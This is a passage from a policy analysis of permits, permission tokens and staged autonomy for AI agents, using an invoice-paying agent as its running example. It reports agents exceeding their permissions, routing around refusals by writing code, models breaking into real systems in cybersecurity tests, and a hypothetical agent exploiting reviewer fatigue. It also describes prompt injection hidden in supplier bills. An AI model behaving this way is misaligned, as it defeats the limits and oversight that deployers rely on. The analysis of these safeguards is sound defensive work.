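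Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them, through their broker, only if the algorithms send orders faster than a set rate, which the exchanges initially put at ten a second. This threshold spares hobbyists the paperwork and focuses attention on software that could disrupt the market quickly. But the order rate is a poor guide to the harm an algorithm could do to its owner, who can lose everything with a single order.

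SEBI had to delay the rules, which suggests that even a narrow registry takes time to build. They were meant to apply from August 2025, but brokers needed longer to prepare their systems. SEBI then introduced the rules in stages and required all brokers to comply by 1 April 2026.

### How the schemes compare

| | Who registers | What the record contains | What anyone tests | What follows from not registering |
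|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia (bill) | An individual, for one agent | A code linked to that person | Nothing | The agent can keep using its owner's ordinary login |
| European Union (from December 2027) | The developer, and any public authority that uses the system | The developer, the system's purpose, its inputs and basic logic, and whether it is still on the market | Nothing at registration, but the developer must already have assessed the system | A fine for the developer |
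| India | The broker, with the exchange | Each approved algorithm and the identifier on its orders | The exchange examines the algorithm before approving it | The broker may not offer the algorithm |

India's scheme is the closest of the three to a licence, because an algorithm that needs approval can't lawfully trade without it. SEBI can require this because every order must pass through a broker and an exchange, both of which it already regulates. By contrast, an Estonian agent might deal with an airline, a phone company and a foreign online shop, and no single body handles all of those transactions.

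India's exchanges also have a much narrower job than an examiner of general-purpose agents would. They need to judge how software places orders on a market they run, whereas the examiner would first have to decide which of an agent's many possible tasks to test. None of the three schemes would apply to the invoice agent, so its deployer could let it start paying bills without registering it under any of them.

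## How would a permit limit what an agent may do?

A permit would let the invoice agent pay certain bills without a clerk, and other software would refuse any payment outside the permit's limits. Computer security already has unforgeable tokens that each give a program the authority to do one thing. Researchers call such a token a "capability", but "permission token" is a clearer name because the token determines what a program may do, not how able it is.

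### Permission tokens

Software often uses a person's login. If the company gave the invoice agent the clerk's password, the agent could pay bills, but it could also change suppliers' bank details and read the payroll, because the clerk can. A permission token states what its holder may do, such as "make one payment from this account in the next 30 seconds". The issuer signs it, so nobody else can change its terms or make a new one. The system that controls access to the account reads the token and allows only what it covers.

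A thief could still copy a token and use it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) therefore ties each token to one agent and one working session. In its banking example, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

Permission tokens make it easier to follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the authority its task needs. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a user whose login opens both project files and personnel records. An agent that used that login to work on the projects would also have access to the personnel records. With tokens, the user's main agent can give a manager agent access to only the project files, and the manager agent can give a database agent permission only to read them.

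Authority can shrink at each handover but never grow. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes the macaroon, a format that adds restrictions to a token as it passes between holders. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require a sub-agent's token to cover the same action and resource as the token it came from. If the original allows *b* uses, expires at time *e* and permits *d* further handovers, the new token's values must satisfy *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*. The last condition guarantees that every chain of handovers ends.

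Comparing tokens one at a time isn't enough where money is involved. If the invoice agent gave ten sub-agents a token for $5,000 each, none of them would have more authority than the invoice agent, but together they could spend $50,000. To prevent this, the sub-agents would have to draw on one shared spending limit.

A token stops working when it expires or when its issuer revokes it. The expiry date is in the token, but revocation must be checked each time the token is used. In *AgentCap*, a gateway checks every link from the sub-agent's token back to the original and refuses the request if the issuer has revoked any of them. A permit could last a year while the tokens issued under it lasted seconds, so a missed revocation would do little damage.

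*AgentCap* also revokes tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused or abnormal request cuts the score by 30%. Three in a row lower it to 0.274, and an agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses all its tokens. This would stop a malfunctioning agent quickly, but a fraudster might also shut down a company's payments by sending it three bad bills.

### A permit for the invoice agent

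Most of this research concerns limits that people or companies choose for their own agents. A permit could use the same machinery, with an authority setting the highest figures and the company free to set lower ones. Here is what the invoice agent's permit might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployer | The company, with its registration number and a contact who can stop the agent |
| Agent version | Version 3.2, with the model, instructions and tools that the certifier tested |
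| Action | Pay suppliers' bills from one named account |
| Permitted payees | The bank accounts of 140 suppliers, on a list that the agent cannot edit |
| Limit per payment | $5,000 |
| Daily total | $20,000 |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 |
| Events that require a person | A new payee, changed bank details, a repeated bill number, or a payment over either limit |

Suppose the agent reads a $4,000 bill from a paper supplier on Tuesday and asks the bank to pay it. The bank looks up the permit and finds it still valid. In a signed statement, the company identifies the agent as version 3.2. The bank has to trust this because it can't inspect the company's computers. The supplier's account is on the list and the amount is under $5,000. The agent has already spent $9,500 that day, and another $4,000 keeps it within the daily limit. The bank makes the payment and sends the company a receipt.

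That afternoon the agent receives a $4,900 bill in the same supplier's name, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. It asks the bank to pay the new account. The payment is under $5,000 and would bring the day's spending to only $18,400, but the new account isn't on the list. The bank refuses and gives the reason, and a clerk phones the supplier on a number the company already had. The bank would refuse whether or not the agent believed the note.

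The daily total stops the agent from paying a $50,000 bill in ten parts. But two copies of the agent could each find $5,000 remaining and both spend it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that would prevent this by reserving the amount against the total before issuing a single-use credential for the payment.

### Proving who gave the authority

The bank also needs evidence that the company authorised this agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. An ID token identifies the user, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both, sets out what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or a place to check for revocation. A service that receives all three can confirm which user delegated what authority to which agent.

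The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people sign in to one service through another or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. This should make it easier to adopt than a new system, though the sign-in provider could track agents, as a registry could. South and colleagues describe the design but report no experiment. Standards bodies are still working on the problem. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that it came up in several groups at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco.

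South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. A list of operations cannot capture a task such as "draft a financial report" well, but ordinary software can list the resources an agent may use, such as folders, accounts and websites, and control access to them. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing permissions on resources and treating plain-language descriptions of the task as guidance.

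People find plain language much easier to write than formal rules, so South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate plain instructions into formal rules. A user might allow an agent into the folders for one project but not the financial ones. The model would turn this instruction into a precise list of folders for the user to correct and approve. This seems practical for a short permit, but South and colleagues warn that with a long one, the user may miss a subtle mistake and an attacker might trick the model into writing a more permissive rule.

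### Why instructions are not enough

The system that receives the agent's requests has to enforce the $5,000 payment limit. If the company only instructed the agent never to pay more, the agent would probably comply most of the time. But the model processes that instruction as text alongside everything else it reads, including the suppliers' bills, and a hostile bill can contain instructions of its own.

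In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic believes that cutting off their access would have prevented the incidents.

Such checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. *AgentCap* measured less than a fifth of a millisecond for each one. It is harder to ensure that every route to the money passes through the check. If the agent can use a second company bank account with an ordinary password, the permit on the first account achieves little. South and colleagues add that when an outside service enforces the limit, the arrangement is only as reliable as that service.

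### Know Your Agent

*The Straits Times* predicted in an October 2026 opinion piece that every individual and business would have to "Know Your Agent", much as banks have to know their customers. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, explains what this would involve for a business or public service. The service would ask three questions before it carried out any consequential request:

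1. Who sent this? The service checks the digital signature of whoever runs the agent.
2. What did the person allow? The permission has to cover this exact action, and the person must not have cancelled it or let it expire.
3. Is it within the service's own limits? These include spending caps, a list of allowed actions, and a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

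If the request passes, the service acts on it and sends the person a receipt showing what the agent did in their name, so they can challenge it. Otherwise, the service refuses the request and gives the reason.

The third question matters most when an agent uses a customer's own login, because the service has no agent signature or permission to check. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting. A spending cap applies whether or not a human is acting.

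The approach is furthest along in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, according to *Provable Authority*. Loosemore doesn't know whether the same methods will work for benefits, health or housing. They may well be harder to apply there, because a benefits claim has no obvious equivalent of a $5,000 limit.

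### Authority that depends on current evidence

The invoice agent's permit has fixed limits, but the reasons for trusting the agent can weaken before June 2027. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, published in November 2026, would adjust an agent's authority as the evidence about the agent changes.

Under its central rule, evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable now. A test report is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if the agent and its surroundings still match the test conditions. If the company replaced the agent's model, last spring's report would remain a valid record of how the old version performed, but it wouldn't apply to the new one. Evidence that meets both conditions supports certain claims about the agent, and a policy sets how much authority those claims justify. That authority can never exceed a ceiling that the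 agent's principal, here the company, has declared. In a licensing scheme, the permit could set that ceiling.

This would give a regulator an option between full permission and revocation. If the agent's model changed, its limit might fall to $500 per payment until the new version passed its tests, and the company could still use the agent to pay smaller bills.

An agent may also have approved requests waiting when its authority changes. Shajari gives the agent's authority a version number that goes up with each change. Each request carries the number that was current when it was approved, and the system refuses requests that carry an old number.

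Shajari tested the design on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 in normal market conditions. Shajari then kept the agent the same but switched the market to conditions that the evidence did not cover. The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. Its authority returned when the market went back to normal.

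In another test, the system approved an order but refused it after such a change, and nothing reached the broker. An irrelevant change, to a dashboard's colour theme, did not affect the agent's authority.

These tests show that the software follows its own rules in one simulated setting. Shajari supplied the market change directly, so the tests don't show that a monitor would detect a real change. If the monitor missed it, the old authority would stay in place. The refusal also happened before the order left the local system. A real broker might already have accepted the order by the time the authority changed.

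The evidence doesn't settle what the limit should be, either. When Shajari gave the same evidence to a policy that allowed more risk, the agent could still place live orders of up to $5,000. For a licensed agent, the regulator would presumably write the policy and so decide how much risk is acceptable. Shajari tested how an agent loses and regains authority, but not how it could earn more in stages.

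### Combined permissions and vague actions

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can only edit the supplier list can't steal anything, and neither can one that can only pay the suppliers on it. An agent with both permissions could add an account and pay it. Companies often divide these jobs between two employees for the same reason.

The best answer so far is to ban certain combinations of permissions. *AgentCap* refuses to issue a token if the agent already holds one that must not be combined with it. Before deployment, the software also checks every pair of permissions in the agent's policy. It checked all 55 pairs in the banking policy, which had 11 permissions, and found nine banned pairs and no remaining way to send sensitive data outside. It can also find rules that are too strict, such as conflicting rules in a customer-service policy that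 made it impossible for any agent to get permission to delete a customer.

But someone has to recognise that a pair of permissions is dangerous before the software can ban it. Three permissions could also be dangerous together even if every pair of them is safe, and two agents could each hold half of a harmful combination. Shajari leaves combinations across several agents to future work.

A permit can also describe actions too vaguely. Permission to "send email" lets an agent send a payment notice to a supplier, but also send the whole payroll to a stranger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a similar example from programming. An agent asks to run a short command that looks like a routine installation, and approving it lets the agent run whatever code the installation file contains.

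A permit should describe the effect it allows. For example, a permit for an agent that handles invoices could allow it to send a standard payment notice to a supplier's address on file, with no attachments and no more than once per bill. This kind of permit doesn't work for an agent that writes original emails, because no simple rule can separate helpful messages from damaging ones. That agent's permit could instead limit who it can write to and require a person to approve any email sent outside the company.

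Even clear limits don't prevent every problem. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. According to the study, agents are also designed to look for another way when they are refused permission. An agent that can run code but can't use the email tool might write a program to send the message. Permission to run any code can therefore undo many of the other limits in a permit, unless the code runs in an isolated environment.

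### Hostile text

An attacker can also misdirect an agent without breaking its limits. One way is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as white text on a white background in a supplier's bill. The agent's token is genuine and the requested action is permitted, but the attacker has chosen the details.

*AgentCap* checks where the important details came from. It accepts a payee that appears in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and rejects one that appears only in untrusted text, such as an incoming bill. The user can still ask the agent to pay someone new.

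Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel and office work. The system cut the success rate of attacks from 33.2% to zero for an agent using GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% for one using the older GPT-4o. It also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them, by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o.

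This is strong evidence that checks outside the model help, though Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the permissions themselves for a known set of tools and ran each test only once. Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o changed only what the agent wrote, which a check on its actions can't catch. Others used details the permissions didn't protect. The example banking permit protects the payee but not the amount, so a hostile bill could perhaps turn a $400 payment to a genuine supplier into one for $4,900. The bank would need to compare the bill with the company's original order to catch that.

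### People who approve everything

If a permit requires a person to approve too many decisions, the agent may end up with no real supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but there are signs that people stop checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews, while they put less effort into their comments. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust alone.

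Hyrax, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's comparison of human testers with an automated reviewer. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems and found that approving everything automatically contributed to 80 of them.

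Automated review is one way to limit what an agent may do, and Anthropic has made it the default for many customers. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous user requests in which automated systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority. Another way is to isolate the agent from anything it could damage, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as hard to maintain because someone has to configure each new ability.

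The invoice agent would do better to ask people fewer, larger questions. Hyrax reports that users who approve nearly every individual request still reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read the plans. A permit is similar because someone considers the limits once and software then applies them to every payment. If an authority sets those limits, a tired clerk can't remove them by clicking "always allow". The clerk would still have to decide on changed bank details and the other listed events, so these need to be rare. A clerk will probably phone the supplier if one account changes a week, but may not if fifty change a day.

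## How would an agent earn more autonomy in stages?

The invoice agent's permit would let it pay some bills without a clerk, but someone has to decide when the agent is ready. New drivers in many places earn a full licence in stages, and several proposals would treat agents similarly. They would give an agent more autonomy as favourable evidence about it builds up, and take autonomy away when the evidence becomes unfavourable.

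### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues show how their five levels differ by describing how one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, would research the economic effects of generative AI at each level.

| Level | User's role | How the agent does the research | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
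| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, so the agent might read reports while the user analyses data | The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to pursue | The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off | The user can approve or refuse, and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
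| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

These levels are too coarse for the invoice agent. The agent is at level 4 while the clerk approves every payment, and it would still be at level 4 if it paid small bills alone and asked only about large ones, because the clerk would still be an approver. A regulator would care a great deal about the difference, so the permit would have to state which payments need the clerk's approval.

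At Level 5, an agent could not ask a clerk about a supplier's changed bank details. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in an "autonomy certificate", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, instructions and tools, in a particular environment. A government agency, non-profit or company could certify agents.

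The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The idea comes from the safety case, a similar argument that a system is safe in a given setting. For the invoice agent, a level 4 case would have to show that the agent reliably stops for approval, including on kinds of bills its developer never tested. The certifier would then run its own private tests and issue the certificate or ask the developer to improve the agent or the case.

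To work out an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which adds human help until the agent passes:

1. The certifier sets a pass mark, say 95% of test bills handled correctly, and lets the agent work alone. An agent that reaches the mark counts as level 5.
2. If the agent falls short, a helper approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would.
3. If that isn't enough, the helper also gives advice, as a level 3 user would, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent passes.
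4. The certifier reads the record of the help and assigns the level that matches it.

The helper can be a person or another AI agent. A full test could take five rounds, so the certifier might start at the level it expects the agent to reach and work up or down from there.

The result reflects both an agent's design and its ability. An agent might be rated level 3 because its developer built it to consult people, or because it was too weak to pass without advice. Only the first kind of agent would be likely to consult anyone once the company deployed it.

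The certificate also would not show that an agent is competent or safe. An agent that asks for approval before every payment could legitimately earn a level 4 certificate even if it drafts terrible payments. With a pass mark of 95%, an agent could reach level 5 while getting one bill in twenty wrong. If it handled 100 bills a week, it would make about five wrong payments a week with nobody checking. Whether it should be allowed to act alone depends on how much those mistakes cost, whether anyone can reverse them, and how closely the test bills resemble real ones.

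An agent's autonomy level can also be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money by itself carries similar risks to one that needs a user's simple approval to do so. The certificate would be useful for setting the agent's maximum level of autonomy, but the company would need separate evidence before letting the agent operate at that level.

### Stages for the invoice agent

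*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a paper on agents that repair computer networks, has a scale of autonomy closer to what the company needs. The agent first suggests repairs, then carries them out after a person approves them, then acts alone while a person reviews its work afterwards. Eventually it handles approved categories of fault with no human involvement. Driverless-car permits and proposals for medical AI follow a similar order.

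The invoice agent could go through four stages. The figures here are only examples:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the clerk does | Condition for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Drafts payments that never reach the bank | Pays the bills as usual and compares the drafts | Two months and 500 bills, with 99% of drafts correct and none to a wrong payee |
| Approval of every payment | Submits each payment for approval | Approves or corrects it | Three months and 1,000 bills, with fewer than 0.5% corrected and none to a wrong payee |
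| Approval above a limit | Pays bills of up to $500 alone | Approves larger bills and checks every small payment the next day | Six months with fewer than 0.2% wrong, and a passed test on forged bills of up to $5,000 |
| Sampling afterwards | Pays bills of up to $5,000 alone | Checks a random 10% and handles the events that the permit reserves for a person | None |

Nobody has established the right figures. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which proposes stages for agents that release software, would let an agent act with approval after it made 30 recommendations with 85% accuracy. Narrow autonomy would require 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions, and the top tier would require 95% success over 100 releases with no policy violations. For the invoice agent, 100 bills might be one week's work, and a week can easily pass without an attempted fraud. The number of cases needed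 is partly a statistical question.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) gives each agent a readiness score, calculated as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, with each input between 0 and 1. Its weights and thresholds are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes. The formula also lets high trust and stability outweigh high risk. An agent with perfect trust and stability but maximum risk would score 0.6, while one with trust and stability of 0.5 and no risk would score only 0.4. For payments, it seems safer to have some failures, such as paying the wrong account, block promotion regardless of the score.

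*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out more detailed promotion rules, under which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The share of its outputs that people had to correct must be below a threshold and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If a reliable automatic quality score exists, enough outputs must pass that check as well. A person must then authorise each promotion.

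Promoting the agent separately for each skill makes sense for the company, because the agent might be ready to pay electricity bills, which come every month for similar amounts, long before it could handle a builder's bill for half-finished work. But if promotion requires improvement, an agent that needed no corrections from the beginning could never be promoted. A low, steady error rate would be a better condition.

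### Demotion and suspension

Weber and Taneja would demote an agent automatically if people have to correct it too often or if it meets cases too different from those it has encountered before. Promotion can wait for a manager, but a delay in demotion could cost money. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* limits the demotion to the type of fault the agent has been failing to handle. Shajari adds that a cooling-off period could keep an agent from switching repeatedly between two levels of authority.

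For the invoice agent, the rules might be:

- **Promotion:** The agent moves up one stage at a time, for one category of bill, after it meets the condition in the table and a named manager signs off. It can't go beyond what the permit allows.
- **Demotion:** The agent drops one stage automatically if more than two of its last 200 checked payments in a category were wrong, or if any payment went to the wrong payee. It must then meet the promotion condition again from the start.
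- **Suspension:** The agent stops making payments at once if one gets past the permit's limits, if someone steals its key, or if the company can't confirm which version is running. A clerk pays the bills until an investigation ends.

Suspension can hurt suppliers as well as the company, so it needs some procedure. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with platforms that want to shut out certified agents, accepts suspension before a full review if the danger is immediate and severe. In disputed or fixable cases, it would give the agent's side notice, time to fix the problem, an appeal and a route to recertification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a suspended agent's records, which would let investigators work out what happened.

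These rules take longer to work as the agent gains autonomy, because the clerk checks fewer of its payments. If the agent pays 100 bills a week with an error rate of 2% and the clerk checks ten, the clerk would find one mistake every five weeks on average. The company would therefore have to count suppliers' complaints and mistakes its auditors find, as well as the clerk's corrections.

It should also track different kinds of mistake separately, because an average can hide a weakness. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot in which another AI model scored an agent's written advice on six qualities. After the requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. A different method of producing the advice raised that score to 0.905. The pilot didn't test whether the promotion rules pick the right agents.

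### What should trigger recertification

An agent can change after it has passed every stage. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a certification life cycle with six states: uncertified, provisionally certified, fully certified, under review, suspended and revoked. Monitoring data or a decision by those in charge would move an agent from one state to another. A properly working agent should always be able to regain full certification once its problems are fixed, and no new contract should be able to rely on a revoked agent. Ruan presents all of this as future work, including the thresholds and what happens to an agent's existing contracts while it is suspended.

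A new model, tool, set of instructions or environment should trigger some retesting. Ruan would require a shorter test for minor updates, and full recertification and a new identifier for major ones. But a small change can have a large effect. For example, adding one sentence that tells the invoice agent to accept changed bank details by email would make it easy to defraud. It would be better to run a short set of tests after every change and use the results to decide whether the agent needs the full set.

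A tool can change without the developer touching the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The company running a tool might also change the tool's description, which would change what the agent can do with it. Feng and colleagues note that a change of environment, such as moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, could alter how it divides work with people. For the invoice agent, a new subsidiary would be a similar change. The agent should probably start again in shadow mode for that subsidiary's bills while it continues to pay the old suppliers.

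The company may not know that the model has changed, because AI providers can update models without telling every customer. Ruan suggests regularly sending the agent the same test inputs and looking for a shift in its responses. The company could have the agent process the same 200 old bills every night and set off an alarm if the results shifted. An alarm that was too sensitive would hold up payments over harmless differences, while one that was too lax would miss a real change. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for programming agents, would automatically demote an agent if a model upgrade worsened its results on repeated tests.

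Some triggers are unrelated to updates. Chan and colleagues point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour could go out of date as it keeps operating, which is a reason for certificates to expire. *AI Deployment Authorisation* would also allow suspension or revocation if a serious incident occurred, the original evidence turned out to be wrong, or a regulator tightened its standards.

An agent that passes the new tests shouldn't regain full autonomy immediately. Shajari argues that success in an isolated test environment may justify small, closely monitored actions in the real world, preferably ones that people can reverse. But the example stages take 11 months, so a company that changed models twice a year would never reach the last one. The company could save time by running the new version in shadow mode while the old version kept paying bills. If the new version did well, it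 could skip the stage in which the clerk approves everything.

### How people extend autonomy in practice

Without formal stages, people decide for themselves how much to trust an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off entirely in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

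Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the increase as small. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and they may have monitored the other 91% of turns carefully or not at all.

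Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users seem to have given the agent more autonomy partly because they had got used to it. That may have been reasonable, since among Anthropic's own staff the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

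Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. A licensor would usually want the opposite, with the closest supervision on the hardest work.

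Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence that people tire of approving things supports it. Payments are a harder case than programming, because a programmer can test code before releasing it, while a clerk who notices a bad transfer a minute later may be unable to get the money back.

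### Approvals given without reading

Tired reviewers are an even bigger problem if their approvals count towards promotion. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. A clerk who clicked "approve" 1,000 times without looking would give a bad agent a perfect record and send it on to the next stage.

They recommend "seeded checks", in which someone plants errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The company could slip 20 false payments a month into the clerk's queue and block them from reaching the bank. If the clerk missed more than two, that month's approvals wouldn't count towards the agent's promotion. The planted errors would have to vary and look realistic, or the clerk would learn to spot them and ignore everything else.

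Feng and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that an agent with goals contrary to its user's might exploit the user's inattention and gradually win approval for riskier actions. Seeded checks would help here too, as long as the agent couldn't tell which payments were false.

### What new drivers can teach us

Graduated driver licensing is the best-studied example of giving people more autonomy in stages. American states began adopting it in 1996. Drivers under 18 first drive with a supervisor, then alone but with limits on night driving or young passengers, and finally without those limits. Temple University's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2019) cites a review of 34 studies in which the median fall in crash rates among 16-year-olds was 15.5%.

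Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, found a possible drawback to graduated licensing. They compared fatal crash rates across all US states from 1986 to 2007. Compared with having no programme, programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers were associated with a 26% lower rate among 16-year-olds but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. For ages 16 to 19 together, the difference was only 3% and could easily have been due to chance. MDedge reports their estimate that programmes of all strengths were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds.

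One explanation in *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) was that teenagers were reaching 18 with less experience driving alone. Another was that some waited until 18 to avoid the stages.

Later research casts doubt on the rise at 18. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014), by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, reports that newer studies had generally found no increase in crashes at 18 and no notable increase in people getting licences at that age. In its own data on 1.65 million new drivers in California and North Carolina, graduated licensing was associated with fewer crashes among people who started driving alone at 16, and made almost no difference to those who started later. *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities* (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005) had also found at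 least 5.6% fewer deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds and no sign of a later rise.

It is less clear that the stages make anyone a better driver. Gilpin (2018), in *Licensure Provisions, Teen Licensing, and Vehicular Fatalities*, found that the effects faded once the restrictions ended, and that the rules had little or no effect on deaths per licensed driver. The rules seem to have saved lives mainly by keeping teenagers off the road. *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, a conference paper, found that a minimum age of at least 16½ for driving alone cut deaths by 14.0% and licences by 34.9%. Compulsory hours of supervised practice were associated with 6.9% more deaths, a surprising result that needs more support. By contrast, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, found that applicants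 aged 16 and 17, who had to complete the full programme, did better in licence examinations than those aged 18 to 24, who didn't have to. But the groups may have differed in other ways.

For the invoice agent, this suggests that a low limit would reduce losses while it lasted, but time spent under the limit would be weak evidence for raising it. A year of correct $400 payments wouldn't show that the agent can spot a forged bill for $4,900, because forgers have less reason to forge small bills. The example stages therefore require a test on larger forged bills before the limit goes up.

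An agent may also gain less from practice than a teenager does. If its model, instructions and memory stay fixed, it will be no better at paying bills after a year, although the company will know more about how good it is. Weber and Taneja's apprentice does learn from corrections, so its early record partly describes an agent that has since changed. The company should give more weight to its recent payments and retest it on old ones in case it has learned something wrong.

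## Could medical AI be licensed the way clinicians are?

Doctors pass examinations and treat patients under supervision as residents before they practise alone. Two groups of American researchers have proposed a similar sequence for medical AI. Utah has let companies test AI that renews prescriptions, with doctors checking every decision at first and fewer later.

### Why device approval fits poorly

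In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews much medical software as a device. The developer states an intended use, such as flagging suspicious spots on lung scans, and supplies evidence that the product does that job. A tester can run the software on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and count the misses. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks.

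A general-purpose medical agent has many tasks to test, such as explaining blood results, suggesting an antibiotic dose and answering a worried parent's questions. Penn LDI points out that it may also have several manufacturers. One company may build the underlying model, a second may adapt it for medicine and a third may supply plug-ins, and it's unclear which of them should answer to the regulator. The FDA can approve some future changes to a device in advance, but the developer has to describe them first, which is difficult when another company controls the model.

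Device approval could still suit a narrow agent, such as one that only renews prescriptions from a fixed list, because a single sentence can describe its intended use.

### An examination, a residency and a licence

Bressman and colleagues would license generative AI much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. An AI system would first pass tests of specific competences, then work under supervision in accredited health systems for a period they compare to a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could restrict it further, as hospitals already do with doctors. The system would take updated tests every year, and its clinical results would be reported annually.

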